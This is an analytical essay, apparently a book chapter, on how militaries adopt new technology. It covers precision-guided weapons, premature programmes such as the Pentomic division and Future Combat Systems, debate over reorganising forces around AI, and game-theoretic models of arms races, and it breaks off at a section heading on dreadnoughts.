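Several of Germany's enemies eventually learned from its example. Overy points out that Germany's lead was short-lived. By the end of the war the Allies fought in much the same way, with far more tanks and aircraft. Conetta adds that they learned to defend against this way of fighting. The British stopped Rommel at Alam Halfa in 1942, and the Soviets stopped the Germans at Kursk in 1943 by arranging infantry, guns and tanks in great depth.

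But this took a long time. More than two years passed between the British army's evacuation from Dunkirk in June 1940 and its victory at El Alamein. The Soviet Union had over 20,000 tanks in June 1941 against 3,255 German ones, lost most of them, and needed another two years before it could fight the Germans on equal terms in summer. Britain survived the delay because of the Channel and its fighter defences, and the Soviet Union because of its size and population.

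France had eight months between the invasion of Poland and the German attack, and signed an armistice six weeks later. The campaign in Poland should have changed other states' beliefs and plans, but analysts discounted it because Poland was not Germany's equal. Imitating Germany quickly would have been difficult in any case. The panzer corps that attacked in May 1940 had changed so much since Poland that, as Conetta says, France could not have copied it six months earlier.

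De Gaulle's plan might not have saved France either. Each of his divisions would have had almost twice as many tanks as a panzer division, and Conetta thinks the divisions would have been cumbersome and too few. The French would have had to discover these problems in battle, as the British later discovered the faults of their own armoured divisions.

France committed early, and expensively, to fortifications and a carefully controlled defence, so its defeat is partly evidence about committing to the wrong thing, not just about waiting too long. Some of its older methods worked better than their reputation suggests. In June 1940 a French infantry division south of Amiens, with almost no tanks or aircraft, held up three reinforced German divisions, two of them panzer divisions, for two days from positions it had prepared in less than a week.

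France sent most of its mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands at the start of the campaign, and the Germans broke through behind them. Conetta suggests that a stronger reserve might have spoiled the attack. France could have held back some of those 18 divisions without a new doctrine or a forecast of what tanks could do.

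## Why did precision strike take decades to change warfare?

France had eight months to learn from the German campaign in Poland, but the US Air Force had much longer to learn from laser-guided bombs. Its best evidence that they worked came from North Vietnam in 1972, and it decided to build its bombing around them nineteen years later, after the Gulf War of 1991. Precision strike as a whole (finding a target and hitting it at range with guided weapons linked to sensors and command networks) took longer still. The first guided weapons date from 1943, and seventy years later only the United States could practise precision strike on a large scale far from home. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007) traces much of this history.

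### Who adopted guided weapons early

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch. In May 1943 an American patrol aircraft sank a German submarine with a torpedo that homed on sound, and that September German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-controlled glide bombs. These weapons were too few to affect the outcome of the war.

American submariners switched to homing torpedoes soon afterwards. A submerged enemy could turn, climb or dive, so a torpedo that ran straight at a fixed depth would almost certainly miss. Fighter crews persisted with guided missiles even though the early ones performed badly. In Vietnam, American crews tried to fire the radar-guided Sparrow missile 612 times and destroyed 56 aircraft (Watts 2006, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*). Fragile vacuum-tube electronics caused much of the trouble, and in 1991 a solid-state version succeeded in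 more than half of 44 attempts. But tank crews kept their guns, because a shell covers three kilometres in about two seconds, too fast for an enemy tank to get out of the way.

Watts concludes that a community of specialists adopts guided weapons early when its targets are elusive and it has no adequate unguided weapon. In the worked example, an army lost nothing by refusing the new weapon. Submariners who refused homing torpedoes, by contrast, would have had only nuclear ones to use against a submerged enemy, so even an unreliable homing torpedo was worth having. Airmen attacking a bridge could drop more unguided bombs instead.

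### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

They had to drop a great many. Airmen measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs fall. For American F-105s dive-bombing defended targets in North Vietnam it was about 500 feet. Suppose that a bomb has to land within 25 feet to do any good, and that misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The number of bombs needed for an even chance of one useful hit is then the square of the ratio between the two distances:

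(500 ÷ 25)² = 400.

With an error of 15 feet, which is roughly what laser-guided bombs achieved, a single bomb has about an 85 per cent chance.

The Thanh Hoa bridge carried a road and a railway over the Song Ma river, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, and most supplies for the war in South Vietnam crossed it. American forces first attacked it in April 1965, with 750-pound bombs and small guided missiles. Over the next three years they flew some 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft. The bridge was still standing when President Johnson stopped the bombing of that part of North Vietnam in March 1968.

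By then engineers had a better method, in which one aircraft shone a laser at the target and a sensor in the bomb's nose guided it towards the reflected light. The US Army had developed the laser equipment, and the Air Force paid two companies to build competing guidance kits. Texas Instruments won partly because its kit was cheaper, which let it run more test drops and improve the design between them. In 1967 the Air Force bought 50 kits for only $1.35 million. Crews tried 76 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between May and August 1968, and more than half hit their targets directly, which was fairly conclusive evidence that the bombs worked.

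The United States resumed bombing North Vietnam in 1972. On 27 April, cloud over Thanh Hoa prevented the use of laser-guided bombs, and five television-guided bombs closed the bridge without bringing down a span. On 13 May, in clear weather, fourteen F-4s dropped 24 laser-guided and 48 unguided bombs and knocked the south-western span off its support. Trains did not cross again that year, but the North Vietnamese soon reopened the bridge to lorries, and American aircraft had to attack it again.

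The contrast between 14 aircraft and 870 sorties slightly overstates the advantage of guidance, because the guided bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds each and the 14 aircraft exclude escorts. But Thanh Hoa was not a fluke, since 48 per cent of the more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs that American crews dropped between February 1972 and February 1973 were direct hits.

### What the Air Force did with the evidence

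RAND analysts called the 1972 results "spectacularly good" and advised the Air Force to press ahead, but it did so only half-heartedly. General John Vogt, who had commanded the air force that bombed Thanh Hoa, later commanded American air forces in Europe. In 1975 he told an interviewer that lasers were not the answer there, because for nine months of the year Europe had either darkness or extremely bad weather. His concern was reasonable, since the weather over North Vietnam had allowed laser bombing for only one eight-hour period during the eleven-day bombing campaign of December 1972. The weapon's success in Vietnam therefore did not show that it would work in Europe, where the Air Force most expected to fight.

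The Air Force also thought it could get precision more cheaply by putting it in the aircraft. The F-16's computer showed the pilot where an ordinary bomb would land, and good pilots did very well with it on practice ranges, where nobody was shooting at them. An aiming error of 5 milliradians is 5 feet for every 1,000 feet between aircraft and target, so a pilot in a 45-degree dive who releases at 3,500 feet misses by about 25 feet. Over Iraq in 1991, pilots often released at about 18,000 feet to stay above guns and shoulder-fired missiles. From there, the same error gives a miss of more than 127 feet.

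Watts puts more weight on culture. A pilot's standing in a fighter squadron had long depended on his dive-bombing, and commanders preferred spending on aircraft to spending on munitions. As with other doubtful services, one can check this explanation by asking whether the Air Force sought the evidence that would have settled its doubts. If it was worried mainly about cloud, it should have wanted a bomb that could be guided without a view of the target. A planning study sponsored by two Pentagon agencies had recommended all-weather guided weapons in 1975. In the late 1980s the Air Force and Navy successfully tested cheap kits that steered a bomb by measuring its motion, with errors of tens of feet. Vogt's doubts were honest, but they do not explain why both services then neglected the kits until after the Gulf War.

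The Air Force did hedge by buying better laser kits and equipment for aiming them at night, but it did not change how it intended to fight. In 1985 it ended one programme with under a tenth of the planned number.

### Soviet theory, American hardware

The 1975 study, to which the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter contributed, suggested that conventional weapons with "near zero miss" might replace nuclear ones for many purposes. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Assault Breaker to see whether such weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. An airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front, and a missile would release small guided weapons above them. By December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown that this was feasible, but the US Air Force remained sceptical.

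Soviet officers took it more seriously. They began discussing the threat in their General Staff's classified journal in the late 1970s, and they ran exercises in which NATO already had such weapons. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) lists the three elements of what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex: precision munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command and control that lets a force strike a target almost as soon as it finds it. Soviet writers expected these systems to reach ten times deeper than the weapons of the Second World War and to destroy a target with a single shot 60 to 90 per cent of the time. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote that they would bring the effects of conventional weapons closer to those of weapons of mass destruction.

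The Soviet Union could not build precision-strike systems. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviets were as much as a decade behind the United States in the necessary computers, and the Soviet economy was failing. Mikhail Gorbachev chose to withdraw from the competition, and in December 1988 he announced that Soviet forces would begin leaving Eastern Europe.

Dima Adamsky attributes the delay partly to national habits of thought. In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter of his book, he writes that the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view of how American weapons would change warfare. According to a summary of his argument in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2010), the Soviets reached this view first partly because their theorists tended to see war as a series of revolutionary cycles. They were looking for the next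 revolution when guided weapons appeared.

This is plausible, but the two sides' situations explain a good deal without it. Since the late 1960s the Soviet Union had invested heavily in tanks and other conventional forces, and the new weapons threatened to make that investment worthless. An army that might have to advance under such weapons had a strong reason to work out what they could do. Each American service, meanwhile, owned a few of the parts and had its own priorities. The United States also did not entirely lack the theory. The 1975 study had sketched a reconnaissance-strike system before most of the hardware existed, but no service had adopted the idea.

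### Marshall's office and the idea of a revolution

The Soviet argument reached Washington mainly through the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studied long-term military competition and that Andrew Marshall had directed since 1973. In a foreword to the edition of *The Military-Technical Revolution* published by CSBA, a Washington think tank, Marshall recalls that in the mid to late 1970s his office noticed Soviet writings about a period of major change. In December 1990 he told Andrew Krepinevich, an analyst on his staff, to stop work on the military balance in Europe and assess the Soviet claim.

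The result was Krepinevich (1992), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, which the office began circulating that July. Krepinevich proposed that warfare was changing as fundamentally as it had between the world wars, when armoured warfare and carrier aviation arrived. He compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks on a large scale. The comparison was shrewd but hard to refute, because almost any shortcoming in 1991 could be explained as typical of a first trial.

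Marshall thought that new operating methods and organisations would matter more than technology, and the covering memorandum urged Pentagon leaders to experiment with them. A 1993 update warned that an enemy unable to match American weapons might fight as a "street fighter state", hiding in difficult terrain or attacking civilians. But most Pentagon war games of the 1990s assumed an opponent with its own long-range precision weapons. The Army later built its Future Combat Systems programme around similar hopes for sensors and guided weapons.

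### Biddle's objection

Those who believed in a revolution in warfare could point to striking figures from the Gulf War. Stealthy F-117 aircraft, which dropped mostly laser-guided bombs, flew 2 per cent of the sorties and struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. An American-led coalition of about 795,000 troops defeated an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand, losing only 240 dead. People usually concluded that bombing had largely won the war before the ground attack began.

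*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that bombing does not explain the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. At the Battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. Better tanks cannot explain the result either. The US Marines mostly had tanks of a 1960s design, without the Army's thermal sights or new armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

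Biddle argues that skill and technology each increased the other's effect. The Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their defensive positions badly, and new weapons let skilled crews exploit those mistakes as efficiently as on a test range. Earlier armies as unskilled as Iraq's had suffered far less. Biddle thinks coalition losses against a competent enemy would probably have matched or exceeded the grim prewar forecasts.

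Biddle's case depends partly on a computer re-creation of 73 Easting, which lets analysts refight the battle with different equipment or tactics, and one tank battle in a desert is a narrow base for general conclusions. He also does not deny that air attack destroyed nearly half of Iraq's tanks in the theatre. But he identifies a real weakness in the 1991 evidence. A general staff that raised its estimate of *p*, the chance that precision weapons work, after watching the war was learning about their value to a well-trained force against a badly trained one. The Iraqi army's collapse in 2003 does not settle the matter, because the skill gap remained. In Afghanistan in 2001, American aircraft and about a dozen special forces teams helped local fighters overthrow the Taliban in weeks, and Biddle accepts that precision air power was necessary there but "far from sufficient".

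### What was still missing

Guided weapons were also a small part of the 1991 air campaign. Watts puts them at under 8 per cent of the munitions that American aircraft and ships used, against over 60 per cent in Iraq in 2003. The number of guided weapons hardly changed between the two wars. The share rose because the number of unguided ones fell from more than 210,000 to fewer than 10,000. The totals for the four main campaigns come from Watts's 2006 briefing:

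| Campaign | Days | Guided weapons used | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | 399 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | 86 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | 68 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | 593 |

In the twelve years between the two Iraq campaigns, American forces acquired most of what they had lacked, including a cheap bomb for bad weather. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using GPS, which the Pentagon had begun planning in 1973. It needs no view of the target and cost about $24,000. In 1999 only the B-2 bomber could carry it, and planners liked it so much that the Air Force quickly used up its stock, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2001 almost every American combat aircraft could drop it. A shortage of equipment had also limited the laser bomb in 1972, when Vogt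 had just six of the pods that let crews aim a laser safely over heavily defended areas.

A bomb that hits its exact coordinates is useless if those coordinates are wrong or out of date. In 1991 American aircraft had almost no success against the mobile launchers that fired Iraq's Scud missiles, even when crews nearby saw a launch. Commanders that year gave only about 20 per cent of sorties a first or changed target after take-off. In 2003 more than 90 per cent received updated target information on the way. On 7 April 2003 a B-1 bomber struck a building in Baghdad where Iraqi leaders were supposed to be meeting, twelve minutes after the decision to attack. Better networks made this possible, along with rules that let commanders act without asking Washington. Finding the target remained the hardest part, and armed forces now also use AI for it.

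Training and doctrine lagged behind the equipment. In the first months in Afghanistan, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defences missed. Watts attributes this to an unreliable targeting pod and to crews who had practised little with such bombs. Air planners switched only after 1991 from counting how many sorties a target needed to counting how many targets one sortie could hit. David Johnson, a RAND analyst whom Watts cites, found in 2006 that Army doctrine still did not reflect how much of the ground war could now be fought from the air.

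Long-range precision weapons remained expensive. A Tomahawk cruise missile could strike from 1,000 miles away as accurately as a bomb dropped nearby, but it cost nearly $2 million. Watts calculated that 250 strikes a day for 30 days would cost about $180 million with JDAM guided bombs and $14.7 billion with Tomahawks. The United States could afford to use precision weapons in large numbers only if its aircraft could get close to the target, which usually meant having bases in the region.

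### Missiles to keep the Americans away

In the early 1990s many American analysts expected other major powers to copy long-range precision strike quickly, but in 2013 Watts still described it as a virtual American monopoly. He says this was because few other states had to fight on the far side of the world, and because the networks needed to hit moving targets proved extraordinarily hard to build and maintain. Russia and the larger European states had the technical ability but did not spend the money.

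Other states learned from the American campaigns that they could use precision weapons at lower cost by attacking fixed targets. An air base or a port does not move, so an attacker needs only its position and an accurate missile, not a network that can find targets in real time. Guidance had also become cheap. A kit the US Army was developing for artillery shells was expected to cost under $3,000 and to cut the typical miss at 30 kilometres from 260 metres to 30. A state that wants to keep American forces out of its region therefore needs far less than the United States needs to get in. It can also fire many missiles at once to overwhelm the defences, and one or two hits may be enough.

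China went furthest. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that the main lessons of 1991 in Chinese military documents were the need for joint operations, which combine the services, and the American notion of a revolution in military affairs. The documents also mentioned better personnel, but gave this less weight than Biddle's analysis suggests they should have. A 2001 Chinese strategy textbook argued, as Ogarkov had, that precision weapons could have a strategic effect like that of nuclear weapons without the political risk of nuclear use. By 2013 China's short-range ballistic missiles threatened Taiwan, and it was developing longer-range ones to reach American bases in East Asia. Watts warned that such weapons could create "no-go" zones for American forces there and in the Middle East.

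China was also adapting the DF-21 ballistic missile to hit an aircraft carrier 1,000 kilometres or more from the Chinese coast. A carrier is much harder to hit than a runway because it moves while the missile is in flight and has to be tracked. For this one purpose China needed the whole reconnaissance-strike complex, though only over its neighbouring seas.

Weaker states and armed groups had fewer choices. Watts thinks that American superiority gave Iran and North Korea a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and pushed insurgents towards ambushes and suicide attacks. The 1991 Gulf War thus led many countries to change their plans, but mostly to avoid fighting the United States the way Iraq had.

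## What happens when a military commits too early?

The US Air Force took nineteen years to build its bombing around a weapon that had already worked. The US Army has made the opposite mistake at least twice, committing to a new kind of force before anyone had shown that it would suit the next war. An early commitment can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy: the technology never works, it works but the plan for using it is wrong, or it works only after the need has passed.

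### Divisions for an atomic battlefield

In the 1950s, American generals expected Soviet atomic weapons to destroy any large body of troops. In October 1956 Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, outlined what the Army called the Pentomic division, which had five small, self-contained battle groups instead of three regiments. The groups would spread out to avoid offering a target, gather to attack, and spread out again. TIME's *The Pentomic Division* reported that all 18 divisions would convert within two years, and that infantry divisions would lose almost a fifth of their men.

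The Army was worried about its budget as well as the Soviets. President Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear weapons that the Air Force and Navy would deliver. James Gavin, a leading advocate of the new methods, later said that the Army had to show it could live with nuclear weapons or "simply go out of business". *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the paratroop generals who led the Army in that decade, notes that the new division closely resembled the airborne divisions they had commanded in the Second World War.

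The Army ran trials, but they showed little about how the division would fare in an ordinary war. In Nevada in 1955, a tank force sheltered 3,000 metres from a thirty-kiloton explosion, advanced within minutes, and turned away 900 metres from the centre because of radiation. Umpires in a large exercise that year ignored casualties from fallout.

Division commanders had to direct sixteen different units with inadequate radios. The Army never worked out how to supply scattered battle groups, and it did not rewrite its main manual for them. In fiscal year 1957, more than 43 per cent of the Army's research and development money went to missiles and atomic weapons. Only 4.5 per cent went to vehicles and 4 per cent to aircraft, although the battle groups needed both to disperse and gather. The Little John, a light atomic rocket meant for division commanders, reached the troops in 1961, the year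 the Army approved the Pentomic division's replacement.

The atomic weapons worked, but the Pentomic plan was wrong because it prepared the whole Army for one kind of war, and some of the equipment came too late even for that. No Pentomic division fought in a war, so nobody knows how much harm the plan would have done.

Some of the thinking behind the Pentomic division may just have been early. Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic division* (2025) reports a proposal by John Moore, a former British defence official, to revive something like it as protection against drones. Troops in Ukraine already operate in groups as small as four to six, but they have not found a safe way to gather for a decisive attack, and the Pentomic division depended on being able to do that.

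### Future Combat Systems

In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said he wanted to be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. Its armoured vehicles would have to fit in a C-130 transport aircraft, so they might weigh 50 to 70 per cent less than existing ones. Sensors and a shared network would make up for the thinner armour by letting crews find and hit the enemy first. The plan became Future Combat Systems, a single programme to develop the vehicles, drones, sensors and network together.

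The Army estimated that Future Combat Systems would cost $92 billion when development began in 2003, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. By 2006 the estimate was $160.7 billion. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, warned that year that the Army still planned to mature the technologies, design the systems and prepare for production all at once. In 2008 GAO calculated that the Army would have invested $39 billion by its 2013 production decision. It also said the Army would probably make commitments to production before it could show that the system worked.

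In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, cancelled the vehicles. He said that relying on better information instead of armour did not reflect the lessons of close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs had forced the Pentagon to spend $25 billion on heavily protected trucks. The program formally ended that June, after the Army had spent at least $19 billion by one count and about $14 billion by another.

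The technology was immature, but the plan was also doubtful, because even a perfect network would not have warned a crew of every buried bomb. The Army also kept requiring that the vehicles be transportable by C-130 as they grew heavier, so it could not easily trade speed of deployment for protection when the war changed.

### Cancelled weapons and troubled ships

Other programmes failed without reshaping a whole service. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes the first four in the table below, and Russell's *Twenty-First-Century Innovation Pathways* (2020) describes the two ships.

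| Programme | Scale | Outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defence | One site, in North Dakota | Opened in 1975 and closed within months | High cost, and doubts that it could stop a large attack |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield for the whole country | Tens of billions of dollars from 1983 | Shifted to shorter-range defences in 1993 | No weapon was ever ready to deploy |
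| Airborne laser | A laser on a modified Boeing 747 | Mothballed in December 2011 | The aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace |
| Naval rail gun, which fires shells by electromagnetic force | About $500 million over fifteen years | Cancelled in 2021 | Barrels wore out, the gun fired slowly and ships lacked the power |
| Littoral Combat Ship | 35 ships by mid-2018, at $478 million each instead of $220 million | Orders stopped in fiscal year 2019 | Equipment for its three missions came late or did not work |
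| Zumwalt-class destroyer | Three ships, 47 per cent over the estimate | The Navy returned to an older design | Most of the promised capabilities had not appeared by 2020 |

The Navy spent about $33 million a year on the rail gun and gave up before building a fleet around it, which was reasonable value for a trial of an unproven weapon. The ships were a worse bargain because the Navy began building them before it had proved the equipment inside them. Russell also notes a reluctance to test.

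Gates's objection to the airborne laser would have applied even if the laser had worked perfectly, and he could have raised it when the programme began.

### Why officials expect too much

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, thinks these failures have common causes. One is the planning fallacy, in which people estimate cost and time from the best case for their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out. Another is motivated reasoning, in which people require less evidence for claims they want to be true than for claims they dislike, so the same test result may convince an enthusiast but not a sceptic.

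Military culture adds to this. American forces prize a "can-do" attitude, which helps soldiers under fire but makes it hard to say that a machine won't work. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, argued that strategic missile defense was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problems. Managers of Future Combat Systems thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

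Officials also have reasons to overstate their case deliberately. Services compete for budgets, and a programme manager whose project is cancelled never gets to show that it works. Lin calls this kind of distortion strategic misrepresentation. He concedes that outsiders usually can't tell it from sincere optimism, though the effect on decisions may be the same.

Suppose the weapon in the worked example has a 0.4 chance of working, but its advocates persuade the army that the chance is 0.6. The army would then commit without a trial at a *qL* of about 8 or more, when it should require 20. At a *qL* of 10, it would commit and end up, on average, 4 worse off than if it had run the trial.

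Lin's account is better at explaining why officials oversell programmes than which programmes fail. Nearly all his cases are American programmes that disappointed, and the managers of successful programmes presumably also wanted funding and stayed optimistic. These pressures also don't explain the opposite error of neglecting a useful technology, as the Air Force did with guided bombs.

Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Early forecasts focus on direct uses, some of which fail, while the indirect uses that matter most are hard to foresee. In 1977, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms in 1991. American forces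 now use GPS in nearly every vehicle and weapon, and worry that they depend on it too much.

The law is a useful warning but a poor guide to individual decisions. It doesn't specify when the short run ends, and people remember GPS partly because it succeeded. Lin himself notes that we hear little about innovations that proved not worth the trouble. In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer judge that new weapons since 1914 have more often disrupted existing ways of fighting than transformed them, and that commanders often need time to learn to use them well. They base this on a survey of famous cases rather than a count, but it suggests that reorganising immediately is seldom worthwhile, even for a weapon with a great future.

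### Remedies for different errors

Most of Lin's advice on buying weapons applies when the danger is that the technology won't work. He recommends managers with technical training, independent reviews, and decision points where money is released only if the equipment reaches a stated level of maturity. These measures would have helped most with Future Combat Systems and the Navy's ships.

Technical tests are much less useful for catching a mistaken plan, because good hardware can pass all of them. The Army's atomic cannon fired a nuclear shell successfully in 1953, but it weighed 83 tons and was too slow and road-bound for the battlefield the generals imagined. To find such mistakes, militaries need exercises in which the opponent can respond freely or start a different war altogether. Officials especially need to be reminded that rivals can copy them. In the early 1970s the United States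 began to deploy long-range missiles that could each strike several targets with separate warheads, expecting a lead that would last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles, and each side then had more reason to strike first in a crisis.

The Pentomic division's replacement shows that the Army could learn. Planners designed it for conventional war but made it adaptable to nuclear war. The Army activated two divisions on the new pattern in February 1962 and tested them for months before converting the others between January 1963 and May 1964. It fought in Vietnam with this structure.

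When a new weapon may arrive too late, the safest course is to keep the old capability until its replacement is in service. Germany's V-2 missiles and jet fighters of 1944 worked, but Lin argues that they came too late and took resources from proven weapons. A force can also issue small numbers of an adequate version early and improve it in use. Lin favours this for cheap equipment, though not for warships, and guesses that locally driven innovation gets under 1 per cent of the Pentagon's $384.3 billion for research and procurement.

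Software may make early commitment less costly, since a company can revise code without rebuilding a factory. The newer defence companies say their AI systems will avoid earlier programs' difficulties for this reason. Lin is cautious about the claim, and Future Combat Systems supports his caution. It depended heavily on software, and delays to its network were among its main problems.

### The case against organising around AI yet

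*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) uses this history to argue that the Pentagon should not yet redesign its forces around AI. Plummer, a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the Pentagon is unlikely to ignore AI and more likely to reorganise too soon. In Plummer's view, a redesign should require extraordinary confidence both that AI will transform war and that it will soon be reliable in combat.

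Plummer doubts the reliability of AI because language models state falsehoods confidently, simple camouflage defeats computer vision, and autonomous systems need clean data that no battlefield guarantees. In one test, marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached a sensor system undetected. Success in business is weak evidence of military reliability because a commercial failure costs time or money, and companies seldom face an enemy trying to deceive their software.

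Plummer would still use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, but would hedge by changing force structure last. Congress would pay to replace outdated computer systems, and independent testers would try to break any model before it helped to select or attack targets. Units would experiment in the field, but defence leaders would delay plans to reorganise until operators trusted the tools.

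Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald also warn in *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (War on the Rocks) that new systems create new weaknesses, such as unmanned aircraft's dependence on satellite links, and that existing skills decay as money moves elsewhere.

### Caution also has victims

Soldiers can die because their army delayed a weapon, but only if the weapon would have worked. A mistaken commitment can also kill soldiers, by taking money from equipment they need now. Thompson warned in *The Logic of Future Combat* that "more soldiers will die" if the Army did not carry out the Future Combat Systems programme as planned. The programme's failure doesn't refute the general point that delay can kill soldiers, but it does show that Thompson assumed the systems would work.

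A better objection is that Plummer lists only failed American military revolutions. The list omits the aircraft carrier and guided bombs, which the Air Force neglected to the harm of its crews. A list of failures is as selective as a list of famous successes, so neither can be used to estimate how likely a military revolution is to succeed.

By December 2026, the leading AI models were also far more capable than when Plummer wrote, and could work alone for much longer. Some of the evidence of brittleness now looks dated, or at least narrow. Lin describes a target-recognition program that developers had trained on pictures of a single missile, taken by one sensor at a slant. When shown several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time and reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. This is a serious warning about narrow training, but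 weak evidence about models trained on vastly more material.

Other premises have held up better. AI's most striking progress has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer before anyone relies on it. A commander choosing a target under jamming usually has no such check, and an enemy will look for new deceptions as the old ones stop working. An army also can't work out which units to disband just because models have become more capable.

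Rapid progress makes success more likely, which favours committing now, but it also means that an army reorganising today would design its units around models that will soon be obsolete. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a year's delay raises the value of a working weapon from 30 to 36. If the chance of success is 0.4, committing now requires a *qL* above 26. If a year of progress has raised that chance to 0.6, the threshold falls to about 14. That considerably weakens Plummer's case for waiting, though it remains sound for a country that does not much fear its rival.

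Plummer's condition for moving is also vague. Operators may come to trust a bad tool, and a service that dislikes AI can always report that its operators are not ready. The Army could instead do what it did in 1962, forming one or two units around the new technology and stating beforehand which results would lead it to convert the rest.

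## When does uncertainty about a rival speed up a race?

An army can run a trial by converting one or two units and waiting for the results, but how long it can safely wait depends partly on its rival. In the worked example the rival committed with a fixed probability, *q*, but a real rival's decision depends partly on what it expects the army to do.

### Two states and one weapon

Suppose that two states face the same weapon with the same numbers. The chance that it works, *p*, is 0.4, and *L*, the loss from coming second to a working weapon, is 40. Each state can commit now or run a trial first. One state's expected results are:

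| | Rival runs a trial | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Run a trial** | 7 | −9 |
| **Commit** | −1 | −1 |

The −9 is the trial's usual 7 minus 16, the expected loss from coming second (0.4 × 40).

If both states expect restraint, both run trials and get 7, because committing would lower a state's payoff to −1. If both expect haste, both commit and get −1, because a state that paused for a trial would get −9. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone, so the outcome depends only on what each expects of the other.

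A state should commit once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, since 7 − 16*q* falls below −1 when *q* passes 0.5. This threshold is lower for more frightening weapons. If *L* were 160, a one-in-eight chance of haste by the rival would be enough. A boastful speech, a false report, or a trial large enough to look like the start of a reorganisation could tip both states from restraint into haste. According to AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

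The table assumes that going first brings no reward except safety from coming second. Suppose instead that a state gains *G* by committing to a working weapon while its rival is still testing. If *G* is more than 20, half of what the latecomer loses, committing is better whatever the rival does. Both states then commit and get −1, although each would get 7 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the original game a stag hunt. Reassurance can work in a stag hunt but fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that fully trusted its rival to wait would still commit in order to gain *G*.

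### How a small doubt spreads

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and those states respond. The political scientist Charles Glaser argued that making another state less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an aggressor. Paul Scharre explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the harm comes from the response, which can leave both states poorer and no safer.

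Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, show that a doubt much smaller than 50 per cent can be enough to cause a rush when each state knows only its own reluctance to rush. In their game, a state gains a little by going first and loses a lot if it is caught waiting.

Suppose that a state loses 16 if it is caught waiting, as in the table, and gains 1 if it goes first. The army in the example loses 8 by rushing, but its rival knows only that this loss is between 0 and 15, with every value equally likely. A state whose loss from rushing is below 1 will rush whatever the other does, and there is a one-in-fifteen chance of facing such a state. That small risk of losing 16 is enough to make any state with a loss from rushing below 2 rush too. The chance of facing a state that rushes is now two in fifteen, so every state with a loss from rushing below 3 also rushes. This continues until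 every possible state rushes, even though each side is 93 per cent sure that the other would rather wait if its rival also waited.

The chain stops if some states are patient enough. If the cost of rushing could be anything up to 30, nearly half of the possible states would wait even if they were certain the rival would commit, and only one in fifteen then rushes. A state may be patient because it borders an ocean or has strong older forces, and it benefits if its rival knows this.

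Talking can also help, even when promises can't be enforced. But every state wants its rival to wait, so an aggressive state will also claim to be peaceful. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) offers a partial solution. States of middling reluctance mostly want to match what the rival does, so they will send a tough message if that makes the rival's next move predictable. Once they have identified themselves, fear no longer spreads through them to more reluctant states, and states that exchange conciliatory messages have more reason to trust each other. With the numbers above, talks can raise the chance that both states wait from zero to about 43 per cent. The chance approaches 100 per cent as aggressive states become rarer.

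Real diplomats are unlikely to follow such a precise script, but the result is a reason not to dismiss unenforceable talks, such as the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026. In the model, the most aggressive states exploit such talks by sending conciliatory messages and then arming. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's without intending to respect the limit.

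### Dreadnoughts

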